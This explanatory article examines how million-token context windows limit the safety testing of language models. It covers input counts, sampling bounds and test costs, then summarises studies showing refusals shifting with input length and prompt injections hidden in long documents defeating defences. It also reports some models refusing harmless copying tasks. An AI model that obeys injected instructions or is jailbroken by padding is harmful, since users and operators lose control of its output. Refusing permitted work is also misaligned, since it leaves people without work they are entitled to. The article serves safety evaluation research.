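# Long context windows and the limits they set on testing and bounding language models

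## What is a context window, and how long have inputs to language models become?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece, or token, at a time by predicting which token is likely to come next given everything before it. The model's context is everything it reads when it produces the next token, including what it has already written. The context window is the largest context, in tokens, that a model or service accepts in one call. In early 2023, a typical window held a long essay. As of late 2026, the leading models accept about a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

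This growth matters to anyone who has to vouch for a model's behaviour, because a longer window admits more possible inputs to test. Length is also one of the few properties of an input that a service can measure exactly before the model reads it, so a developer could in principle pick a limit, test the model up to it and reject anything longer. That would make length a candidate for an operational bound, meaning a stated limit on how a system may run that outsiders can check and the developer can enforce. Whether it would be a good bound depends first on what a token count measures, and then on how length affects a model.

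### Tokens

A token can be a single character, such as "z", or a whole word, such as "cat". A long word splits into several tokens. Tokenization is the splitting of text into tokens, and a model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it uses. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Images and audio also become tokens before a model can process them.

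The average number of words per token varies from model to model. AI Toolbox, a website that publishes guides to chatbots, estimates that a million tokens is about 750,000 words for Gemini and roughly 555,000 for Anthropic's Claude models with the tokenizer introduced in Claude Opus 4.7. So a million-token limit allows about a third more English text on Gemini than on those Claude models.

### How a conversation reaches the model

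A chat model keeps no memory between calls. Its weights, the numbers that training has set, stay the same while people talk to it, and nothing from the last exchange lingers inside it. The continuity comes from the service around the model, which sends the whole conversation again each time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of documentation for programmers, sets out the cycle: the input at each turn contains all the earlier conversation plus the new message, and the model's reply then becomes part of the next input. (A turn here means one message from the user together with the model's reply.)

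Suppose, as an invented but ordinary example, that a service places 1,000 tokens of instructions at the start, the user writes 200 tokens per turn and the model answers with 300. The first call has an input of 1,200 tokens. The hundredth has an input of 50,700, though the user has again typed only 200. Over the hundred calls, the model processes about 2.6 million tokens of input for a conversation of only 51,000 tokens.

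A question at the end of a long chat is therefore a different input from the same question at the start. In this example, the model wrote more than half of the text before the final question.

A conversation that continues long enough will fill the context window. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's API returns an error. Chat apps can instead drop the oldest messages first, and some services replace older material with a summary, which is called compaction.

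### What fills a window

The user's typing is often the smallest part of the context. Most services begin with a system prompt, in which the developer tells the model what its job is and how to behave. The user's messages, any attached documents and images, and the model's earlier replies come next. If the model can use tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, the descriptions of those tools and every result they return also take up space. Anthropic counts all of this towards the window, along with the answer in progress and the reasoning that many models write out before answering.

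Google tells users of its Gemini app that a million tokens is up to 1,500 pages of text or 30,000 lines of code, which is around 670 tokens a page and 33 a line. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts a short novel at about 100,000 tokens, using *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* (some 75,000 words) as its example. A program of 3,000 lines is about as long in tokens. Large code repositories are far longer. 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had helped the team behind the Chrome browser to restructure tens of millions of lines of code. At 33 tokens a line, even ten million lines would fill more than 300 windows of a million tokens, so a model can only work on such a repository in pieces.

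Images fill a context window much faster than text. Epoch AI assumes about 250 tokens per image, so a model that operates a computer by looking at two screenshots a second would use a million tokens in 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. Epoch AI also estimates that everything an office worker reads and thinks in a day comes to roughly 100,000 tokens, so a million would cover about ten days.

Agents are models that work through a task by repeatedly calling tools, and their context windows fill mostly with tool output. Much of an agent's long context is therefore material that neither the developer nor the user wrote, and that perhaps neither has looked at.

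### Why length was expensive

The obstacle was a step called attention, in which the model works out which tokens in its context bear on which others. Standard attention compares every token with every other. Doubling the number of tokens therefore quadruples the work, as Dotson explains in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents* (2026). A context of 4,000 tokens means 16 million pairs. A million tokens means a trillion pairs, which is 62,500 times the comparisons for 250 times the text. (Attention is only part of the bill; much of the other computation in a model grows in simple proportion to length.)

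Several changes made long inputs less expensive to process. Chips improved, and programmers rewrote the attention step so that it no longer holds the whole grid of comparisons in memory at once. Some designs use sparse attention, which skips most pairs and computes only those likely to matter. Caching helps particularly with conversations, where each call repeats nearly all of the previous one. The service can store the intermediate results for the repeated part and compute only what is new. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists cached input at a tenth of the normal price.

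Public prices are only a rough guide to the cost of processing long inputs. At the prices in Anthropic's *Models overview*, filling the 200,000-token window of the older Claude Opus 4 costs $3. Filling the million-token window of Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4, a third more for five times as many tokens. OpenAI still charges more for long prompts, doubling the input price of the whole request once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. The longest prompt that GPT-6 Astra accepts therefore costs about $18, or under $2 if the whole prompt is already cached.

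Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a context window of 10 million tokens but, according to Epoch AI, did not release it because it was too expensive to run.

### From 4,000 tokens to a million

At the start of 2023, a context window held around 4,000 tokens. By April 2024, when Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), some models accepted a million or more. Epoch AI estimates that context lengths grow by a factor of 30 per year.

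Context windows in the leading developers' products have not grown at that rate. Thirtyfold growth each year from a million tokens in April 2024 would have meant 900 million by April 2026, and no leading developer sells anything near that. Instead, a million tokens went from exceptional to ordinary. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a window of 400,000 tokens (eWeek, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*), and its successors have more than twice that. Anthropic's models had windows of 200,000 tokens up to Claude Opus 4.5 and moved to a million with Opus 4.6. Its small, cheap model was the last to change. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts 200,000 tokens, while Haiku 5.5 accepts a million, like the rest of the current range.

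OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 with the same limits as GPT-6 Astra, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry. Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later. Its context window is one million tokens, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, which cites Google's own list of models.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | How input and output share it | Source |
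| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | output up to 128,000 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | input up to 922,000, output up to 128,000 | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | input, reasoning and output draw on one total | 杨 |
| Savant | 4,000,000 | | Dotson |

Savant is the outlier, with a context window of 4 million tokens. Subquadratic, a start-up that builds its models around sparse attention, released it on 2 December 2026. The company had launched in May with a model it advertised at 12 million tokens, and intends to bring Savant up to that figure. Its chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson that he had started with the smaller window so that customers could get used to that size first.

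### What users actually get

A product's context window can be much smaller than that of the model it is built on. In May 2026 Google gave Gemini app users without a paid plan a context of 32,000 tokens, subscribers to its cheapest plan 128,000, and subscribers to its two more expensive plans the full million. Even the million-token figure is disputed. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, collected complaints from users who found that the app accepted a huge file but lost track of earlier instructions later in the same chat. One user put the working limit at about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. These are anecdotes, and Google had not replied when the article appeared. Some users also noted that Google's tool for developers did offer the full window, which would be consistent with a limit in the app rather than the model.

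Businesses often choose to stay well below the maximum. Whedon told Dotson that the firms his company works with typically keep to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. He sells longer windows, so he has a reason to describe the demand as untapped. But businesses also have a clear reason to use fewer tokens, since Anthropic itself warns developers that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows.

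Safety depends on more than typical use, because someone who wants to misuse a model can send an input of any length up to the service's limit.

### What a model picks up from its context

A longer context gives a model more facts to look up and more examples to adapt to. A model shown a few dozen customer complaints, each with the department that should handle it, will usually sort the next complaint the same way, even though its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning, and each example, a question with its answer, is called a "shot". Developers treat the ability as a selling point. Google Cloud's *Long context* links the Gemini models' skill at it to their long windows and advises programmers to start by putting all their material into the context.

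The same ability matters for safety. Before releasing a chat model, a developer puts it through safety training, which adjusts the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests, such as one for help building a bomb. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what this training taught it to refuse.

Safety training changes a model's weights once, before release, but the context is new with each call and can lead the model to behave differently from how it was trained to. In 2023 the context could be up to 4,000 tokens long.

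### In what sense length is unbounded

Every call to a model has a maximum context length. Gemini 4 Argon can process a context of at most 1,048,576 tokens, so in a strict sense both the length of its input and the number of possible inputs are bounded.

The maximum is a design choice that developers make by weighing cost, accuracy and what competitors offer. The published figure may be well below what a developer's engineers can already run, as it was when Google held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini. The limit was 4,000 tokens in 2023 and is a million now, so a safety test that covered every length a model accepted in 2023 would have covered less than half of one per cent of the lengths its successors accept. The window does not limit how long a task can last, because compaction lets work continue after the window has filled.

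Developers choose the maximum length of a context window, and they can also lower it. Google already sets three different limits in the Gemini app depending on what the customer pays, so serving a model with a window far shorter than it can handle is an established commercial practice.

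## How many different inputs are possible, and how much of that can testing cover?

The surest way to test a program is to try every input it accepts. This takes a thousand attempts for a three-digit lock but is impossible for a language model. A short calculation shows that the model accepts far too many inputs.

### Counting the inputs

If a model's vocabulary has V tokens, there are V possible inputs of one token and V × V of two tokens. Each further position multiplies the total by V, so there are V^L possible inputs of L tokens.

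With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a realistic round number, there are 10^80 (a 1 followed by 80 zeros) possible inputs of 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. That is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. For inputs of a million tokens, there are 10^5,000,000 possibilities. Written out at 3,000 digits to a page, that number would fill almost 1,700 pages.

Nearly all of these inputs are as long as the window allows. All the inputs shorter than a million tokens together number about a thousandth of one per cent of those with exactly a million. Lowering the limit by one token would therefore remove 99.999 per cent of possible inputs but still leave 10^4,999,995, so the share of possible inputs that a limit rules out is a poor measure of how useful the limit is. Testing every input would be feasible only with an extremely low limit, since two tokens already allow ten billion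 inputs and three allow a million billion.

### Counting only plausible English

Most of those inputs are gibberish, and a tester might reasonably ignore them. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how predictable ordinary text is, which gives a way to count the texts someone might plausibly write. He had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, telling them the right letter after each mistake. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly on the first try. When the person knew the previous 100 letters, 80 of 100 first guesses were right.

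Letters this easy to guess carry little information. Shannon estimated that literary English carries about one bit per character, where a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A four-character token therefore carries about four bits, equivalent to a choice among 2^4 = 16 equally likely tokens. So a plausible text has about 16 effective choices at each position instead of 100,000. That still allows about 16^100, or 10^120, plausible paragraphs of 100 tokens (about 75 words).

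| Length in tokens | Any sequence of tokens | Plausible English only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10^80 | 10^19 |
| 100 | 10^500 | 10^120 |
| 1,000 | 10^5,000 | 10^1,204 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^5,000,000 | 10^1,204,120 |

The figures in the right-hand column are rough. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Shannon's lower and upper bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, which would put the number of plausible 100-token paragraphs between 10^72 and 10^156. Shannon thought that structure running across paragraphs and chapters might make long texts more predictable than his figure implies, so the estimate in the last row may be much too high. But even at 0.1 bits per character, the number of plausible million-token texts would have 120,000 digits.

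People also send models text that isn't literary English, such as program code, spreadsheets, other languages and typing errors. Shannon found newspapers, scientific writing and poetry harder to predict. Gibberish is not always safe to ignore either, because someone looking for a weakness can type anything.

### Images, files and conversations

The V^L count covers only text. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^10,000 forms, or about 10^3,010. If an image takes up 250 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, 250 tokens of text would allow only 10^1,250 inputs. The difference is far larger for colour images.

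Many inputs are possible even when the content is fixed. A user who attaches 20 files can put them in 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, and each order gives the model a different sequence of tokens.

Conversations also branch with each message. Suppose each message could go only one of two ways, though real users have many more options. After 11 messages there are 2,048 possible paths. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) generated all of them, then used samples for longer dialogues. After 101 messages there are 2^101 paths, or about 2.5 × 10^30. A computer going through a billion paths a second would need about 80 trillion years to finish.

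### What a sample can show

Testers who cannot try every possible prompt can estimate how often a model fails by testing a random sample. The number of possible prompts barely affects the accuracy of this estimate, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million people as in one of 3 million.

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the prompts it receives, and testers draw N prompts at random from the same source. The chance that the model passes one test is 1 − p, so the chance that it passes all N is (1 − p)^N. For small p this is very close to e^(−pN), which falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/N, at least 95 per cent of samples of this size would therefore contain a failure. Testers who have seen no failures can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/N.

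A million clean tests therefore support a claim that the model fails on fewer than three prompts in a million. Even if that claim is true, a service that handles a billion prompts a day could fail nearly 3,000 times a day. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending the chatbot more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, which would raise the figure to about 7,500. To show that a model should fail less than once over its next M uses, testers need about 3M clean tests, or three times as many tests as uses.

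The 3/N rule also depends on the quality of the tests. A thousand rewordings of one prompt are much closer to a single test than to a thousand. A person or program also has to recognise the failures. If an automatic grader catches only half the failures, a clean result supports a bound of 6/N instead of 3/N.

A sample of test queries can give a developer some warning of failures too rare to appear in it. A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given bad behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the sample grows, which let them forecast failures across up to a thousand times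 as many queries as they had tested. But the forecasts extrapolate from the sampled queries, so if those are all short, the forecasts offer little help with long ones.

### Very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how much testing it would take to prove that software is safe enough to control an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

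Butler and Finelli also considered whether programmers could shorten testing by fixing each bug they found and projecting the fall in the failure rate, instead of testing all the way to the target. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take 340,000 years, because rarer faults take longer to show up. A developer who patches a language model after each reported failure faces the same difficulty, since the remaining failures are the ones that tests rarely trigger.

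Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and doesn't have to wait for events to happen in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could show a system meets the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months if it receives one input a day in use and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. But a popular chatbot receives inputs far more often. A billion prompts a day is more than 11,000 a second, while a flight-control computer reads about ten inputs a second.

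Other specialists have been a little more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubted that doing so would be practical in every such case. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. Both views are compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which concerns systems that must fail less than once in ten million hours.

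Whether testing a language model is enough depends on how rare a failure has to be. With 300,000 tests and no failures, a developer can show that a model fails on fewer than one ordinary prompt in 100,000, which is good enough for many purposes. If the failure is giving someone working instructions for a weapon, the developer may want to show that it should not happen even once in a year. At a billion prompts a day, that would take about a trillion tests without a failure.

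### When use differs from the tests

These figures hold only if the prompts in actual use come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the test prompts. Long inputs are one case where this assumption can fail.

Suppose a developer draws a million test prompts at random from its records, where only one prompt in 100,000 is longer than 500,000 tokens. The sample will contain about ten such prompts. If the model passes all million tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate across all prompts is below about three in a million. At the same confidence level, however, the ten tests on long prompts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent on prompts of that length. Suppose the developer then adds a feature that lets people attach whole archives, and the share of long prompts rises to one in a hundred. The model and the test results have not changed,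 but a service with a billion prompts a day would now receive ten million long ones and could fail on as many as 2.6 million of them.

Butler and Finelli's calculations assume that the chance of failure is the same for every input. They pointed out that if it changed during a mission, testers would have to put the system into the state it would be in at each point and test it there, which would require even more testing. For a language model, context length corresponds to time in the mission. If the failure rate changes with length, a single rate for the whole service does not show the change, and the developer needs a separate sample for each range of lengths.

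An adversary is a harder problem than a change in use. Someone who wants a harmful answer searches for a prompt that works rather than drawing prompts at random. They learn from each refusal and may share what they find with thousands of others, who can all send the same prompt. A failure that ordinary users would trigger once in a trillion prompts can then happen every day. No number of clean random tests rules this out, and the 3/N rule does not address whether an adversary could find a failing input with reasonable effort. Developers therefore also hire people, and use other models, to attack a system deliberately. Such a search can show that a weakness exists, but finding nothing shows only that those attackers did not find one in the time they had.

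### What long tests cost

List prices give a rough idea of what it would cost a developer to test many long inputs. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. At that price, a million tests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $8,000, and a million tests of a million tokens each would cost $8 million. (In practice, the million-token inputs would have to be slightly shorter to leave room for a reply.) Replies of 500 tokens would add $20,000 in either case.

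The gap is wider for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI charges a higher rate for long prompts. At list prices, a million tests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000, while a million tests at the longest input the model accepts would cost about $18.4 million.

Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a 50% discount for large batches of requests that can wait, which would reduce the $8 million to $4 million if it applies to Fable 5.2 as it did to the previous version. Caching saves the most. Cached text costs $0.20 per million tokens to read on Fable 5.2, so a tester could follow one long context with a million different questions for about $200,000. But because all those tests would share one context, the tester would learn a lot about how the model behaves after that particular text and almost nothing about long contexts in general.

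A large AI company can afford $8 million, but that buys a million tests at only one length. A million tests at each of ten lengths, from 100,000 tokens up to a million in equal steps, would cost $44 million. On a service with a billion prompts a day, lowering the bound from 3,000 failures a day to three would require a billion tests with no failures, which would cost $8 billion at full length. If the limit were 10,000 tokens, a million tests at the maximum length would cost $80,000. The developer's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but the ratio between the costs of long and short tests would be similar.

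Producing the test contexts and judging the replies may be harder than paying for the tests. A million contexts of a million tokens each contain as much text as ten million short novels. Nobody can write that much by hand, so the developer would have to take it from users' records or have a model generate it. Users' records may contain few contexts that long, and generated text may differ from what people send. A person or another model then has to read enough of each context to judge whether the reply was acceptable.

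### Why an adding circuit is different

Engineers routinely verify systems that have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. A circuit that adds two numbers of 64 binary digits each has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. Yet computers contain such circuits, and people have good reason to trust them.

The reason is that the circuit, in its simplest design, adds as children learn to, column by column from the right, carrying a digit where necessary. Each column has a small cell that takes three binary digits: one from each number and the carry from the column before. These have only eight combinations, so an engineer can check them all. If the cell is right in all eight cases, and an inspection of the wiring confirms that the circuit is a chain of 64 such cells, then the first column and its carry are right,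 so the second column is right, and so on to the end, for every possible input.

The size of V^L therefore rules out only brute force. To do better with a language model, testers would have to find structure that lets them treat enormous numbers of inputs as one case. The adder makes this easy because the digits to the right of a column can affect it only through a single carried digit. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the carry, because attention lets every earlier token influence the next one directly, in ways determined by training rather than by an engineer.

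### Grouping inputs into cases

In software testing, an equivalence class is a set of inputs that a program handles in the same way. Suppose that a ticket machine lets children under 5 travel free, charges half fare from 5 to 15, and charges full fare from 16. A tester only needs to try one age from each group, plus the ages on either side of each boundary, where mistakes are most likely. This is sound because the tester can read the program and see that it compares the age with 5 and 16 and does nothing else with it. Without access to the program, the tester would have to guess which ages it handles in the same way.

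Combinatorial testing, also known as t-way testing, is used for systems with many settings. It assumes that most faults are triggered by a combination of only a few settings. Testers therefore choose a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t settings appears at least once. For example, three on-off switches have eight combinations, but four tests cover every combination of any two switches: one test with all three off, and one for each way of having exactly two on. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every combination of any two.

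The method is impractical when applied directly to tokens. If each position in the context is a setting with 100,000 possible values, any two positions have ten billion combinations, and each test can cover only one of them. Covering every pair would therefore take at least ten billion tests. At a million tokens each, ten billion tests would cost $80 billion with Fable 5.2. Even then, the tests would cover far too little, because a harmful request usually takes more than two tokens to express.

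A tester could choose broader settings instead, such as the language, the topic, the length of the context, the number of files and the place where the request appears. This is a sensible way to plan tests, and it would expose failures that a random sample of ordinary use would miss. But it can stand in for all the untested inputs only if the model really does treat inputs with the same settings alike. For long contexts, three things in particular would have to hold:

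- **Length:** the model responds to a request in the same way however much unrelated material comes with it.
- **Position:** it makes no difference whether the request is at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.
- **Order:** rearranging the files or earlier messages, where their order has no bearing on the request, does not change the response.

If all three held, the 2.4 × 10^18 orders of 20 files would count as one case, and a short test would be as informative as a long one. Models do behave this way to some extent; otherwise testing them would be pointless. For example, we don't expect a model that declines a request to grant it because of an extra comma. But adversaries search for the exceptions, and a tester cannot find them by reading the model's weights, as they could find the age limits by reading a ticket machine's program.

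In-context learning is another reason for doubt. Its effect may build up over hundreds of examples, with no two or three making the difference by themselves. Tests that cover every pair or triple of settings are poorly suited to finding such a failure. Anthropic's warning that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows is evidence against the length condition for ordinary tasks. Testers can check whether the condition holds for refusals by placing requests that a model declines when they appear alone into longer and longer contexts. If length made no difference to refusals, $8,000 worth of short tests could replace $8 million worth of long ones.

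## Does a model treat the same request differently inside a longer input?

Input length affects how a model responds to a request, including whether it refuses, but the effect differs from model to model. In one experiment, one model refused about eight times as many harmful tasks when 200,000 tokens of extra text were added, while another refused far fewer. This section starts with the evidence on ordinary accuracy, because a model has to notice and understand a request before it can refuse it.

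### Accuracy

In the simplest test of long inputs, the "needle in a haystack", a tester hides one sentence in a long document and asks a question that the sentence answers. Models score almost perfectly when the question and the sentence share the same words. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on harder versions. Chroma sells software that picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything, so it benefits if people distrust long inputs. But the design was careful, because the researchers kept the question and the hidden sentence the same and varied only the amount of text around them.

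Models answered questions about a sentence hidden in a text less accurately as the text grew, and accuracy fell faster when the sentence answered the question in different words. The same models had handled those questions in short texts, so the questions themselves weren't too hard. Adding sentences that resembled the answer also reduced accuracy. When the question was about writing advice from a college classmate, a sentence about advice from a college professor lowered the scores, and four such sentences lowered them further.

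A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past chats. Every model did much better with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than with the whole history of about 113,000 tokens. The researchers also asked models to copy exactly a text of up to 10,000 words, all identical except one. Every model's accuracy fell as the text got longer. At around 2,500 words, some models began to refuse this harmless request. GPT-4.1 refused 2.55 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89 per cent, with some of Claude's refusals citing copyright concerns.

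Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones handle long inputs much better. The MRCR test hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the fifth. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0 per cent at 128,000 tokens and 16.4 per cent at a million. By March 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent at a million. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, compared with 73.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores come from different test runs, so small gaps between them mean little, but a rise from 16 to 96 per cent is a real improvement. GPT-6 Astra still does slightly worse on the longest inputs than on those between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, where it scored 100 per cent.

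Harder tasks show a larger drop. In GraphWalks, a model reads a long list of links between points and traces routes outwards from one of them. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to the blog Agentpedia, which draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Length is only part of the reason. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input also contains a bigger network, which makes the search harder. On an easier GraphWalks task, which asks only for the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

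Models also leave information out of their answers. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests them on long, fragmented medical records. As of late November 2026, the best accuracy score was 98.9 per cent, but the best completeness score was 64.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest share of answers that were complete and did not contradict the record, at 43.9 per cent. Artificial Analysis gives no scores by length, so the omissions may have causes other than input length. Omissions also matter for safety, because a model may overlook the paragraph that makes a request harmful.

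### Refusals by agents

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured how agents' refusals change with input length. They used AgentHarm, a set of 44 harmful tasks in areas such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless tasks for comparison. The agents work with simulated tools, such as an imitation search engine. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that failures were unlikely to come from the difficulty of the task itself. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, which in the main experiment were random and came after the task.

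| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% to about 10% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | mostly steady, with a jump near its 128,000-token limit | fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | very high throughout | steady up to 10,000 tokens; no longer tests |

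The figure of 10 per cent for Grok 4 Fast comes from the paper's abstract, but the results section gives the rate as half its original level, which would be about 40 per cent. Either way, Grok's refusal rate fell over the same range of input lengths in which GPT-4.1-nano's rose. A developer therefore cannot assume that longer inputs will make a model more or less cautious just because they had that effect on another company's model.

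A higher refusal rate is not necessarily an improvement. GPT-4.1-nano got worse at harmless tasks as it refused more harmful ones, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. Chroma also recorded refusals of harmless copying tasks, which is consistent with that suspicion. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate also didn't keep rising, and was lower with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000.

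Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the input grew, but this didn't make it more useful to a criminal in this experiment, because by 200,000 tokens it could not complete even harmless tasks. A model that refuses less often in a long context and still works well there would be more dangerous, and the MRCR scores show that the newest models keep track of very long inputs.

Some agents refused only after they had used a tool. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew as the input got longer, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that looks something up or sends a message before refusing may already have done part of the harm.

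Random tokens do not closely resemble an agent's usual context, and Hadeliya and colleagues did not test padding made of tool results or code. They also accessed the models through commercial services that may apply their own safety filters, so some of the refusals may have come from those filters.

### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

A harmful aim in a stack of attached files may become clear only when the model connects several passages. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. In one condition, the request appeared outright somewhere in the text. In the others, the model had to infer the same aim from two, three or four passages, and with four it also had to supply a missing link. The user's final question was always neutral.

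These are the average shares of answers that Fu and colleagues counted as safe:

| How the harmful aim appears | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two passages to combine | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| A chain of three passages | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four passages and a missing link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Having to infer the request's aim reduced safety far more than input length did. It lowered the share of safe responses by 40 to 48 percentage points even without padding. Padding the input lowered the share by another 12 to 15 points, with nearly all of that drop occurring by 16,000 tokens. When the aim was explicit, six of the models still responded safely every time at 64,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55 per cent, and the average without it was about 97 per cent.

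The averages again combine opposite trends. In the hardest condition, 12 of the 15 models were less safe at 64,000 tokens than with no added text. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, fell from 93 to 37 per cent. But Alibaba's Qwen3-next rose from 29 to 64 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9 to 36. With 100 requests per condition, chance could explain a difference of several points, but not changes this large.

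The models could often work out what the user wanted and still didn't refuse. To check whether they had lost track of the passages, Fu and colleagues scattered harmless aims in the same way, and the models pieced those together with high accuracy. Giving the models more time to reason before answering made them refuse more often, but it used more computation and didn't eliminate the unsafe answers. The scoring was also lenient towards the models. The automatic judge recorded a failure only when an answer earned the top mark for carrying out the harmful request, so partial help didn't count.

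Lu and colleagues (2025) found that text related to a harmful request weakens a model's safety more easily than unrelated text. Their set of safety tests, *LongSafety*, used contexts of around 5,000 tokens, which is 0.5% of a million-token window, so the results provide little evidence about the longest inputs. But they suggest that a tester who pads every request with random or unrelated text may miss failures that a relevant document would expose.

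### Instructions hidden in documents

So far, the harmful request has come from the user, but documents can also contain instructions. If a user asks a model to summarise an email that contains an instruction to include a particular link, the model may follow that instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because models cannot reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from other text in the context. Some academics have put hidden instructions in their manuscripts to get better marks from AI reviewers.

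Earlier tests of prompt injection mostly used inputs of tens to a few hundred tokens. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens and four common jobs: reviewing research papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising email. They tested two of the strongest existing defences. MetaSecAlign 8B is a small model with extra training to ignore instructions inside documents, and PromptLocate finds the suspicious passage and deletes it. On three older tests with shorter inputs, attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time against either defence. On LongPIBench, they succeeded 78 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign 8B and 45 per cent against PromptLocate.

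The older tests differ from LongPIBench in more than length, so Liu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They kept the research paper, the attack and the model the same and varied only how much of the paper's harmless text they included: the abstract, the abstract and two sections, or the whole paper. From the shortest version to the longest, the share of attacks that worked rose from 13 to 45 per cent against PromptLocate and from zero to 78 per cent against MetaSecAlign 8B. Elsewhere they report higher rates for full papers, 56 and 100 per cent respectively, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

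This is strong evidence that a defence can work on a short document and fail on a longer one containing the same attack. However, all the defence tests used models with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and Liu and colleagues warn that the larger version of MetaSecAlign may do better. They also don't know why the extra text helps the attacker. It may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, or change where the hidden instruction sits relative to the real one. Newer models without a special defence are still vulnerable. The most effective hand-written attack made GPT-5.6 produce the attacker's preferred result 61 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent without any attack.

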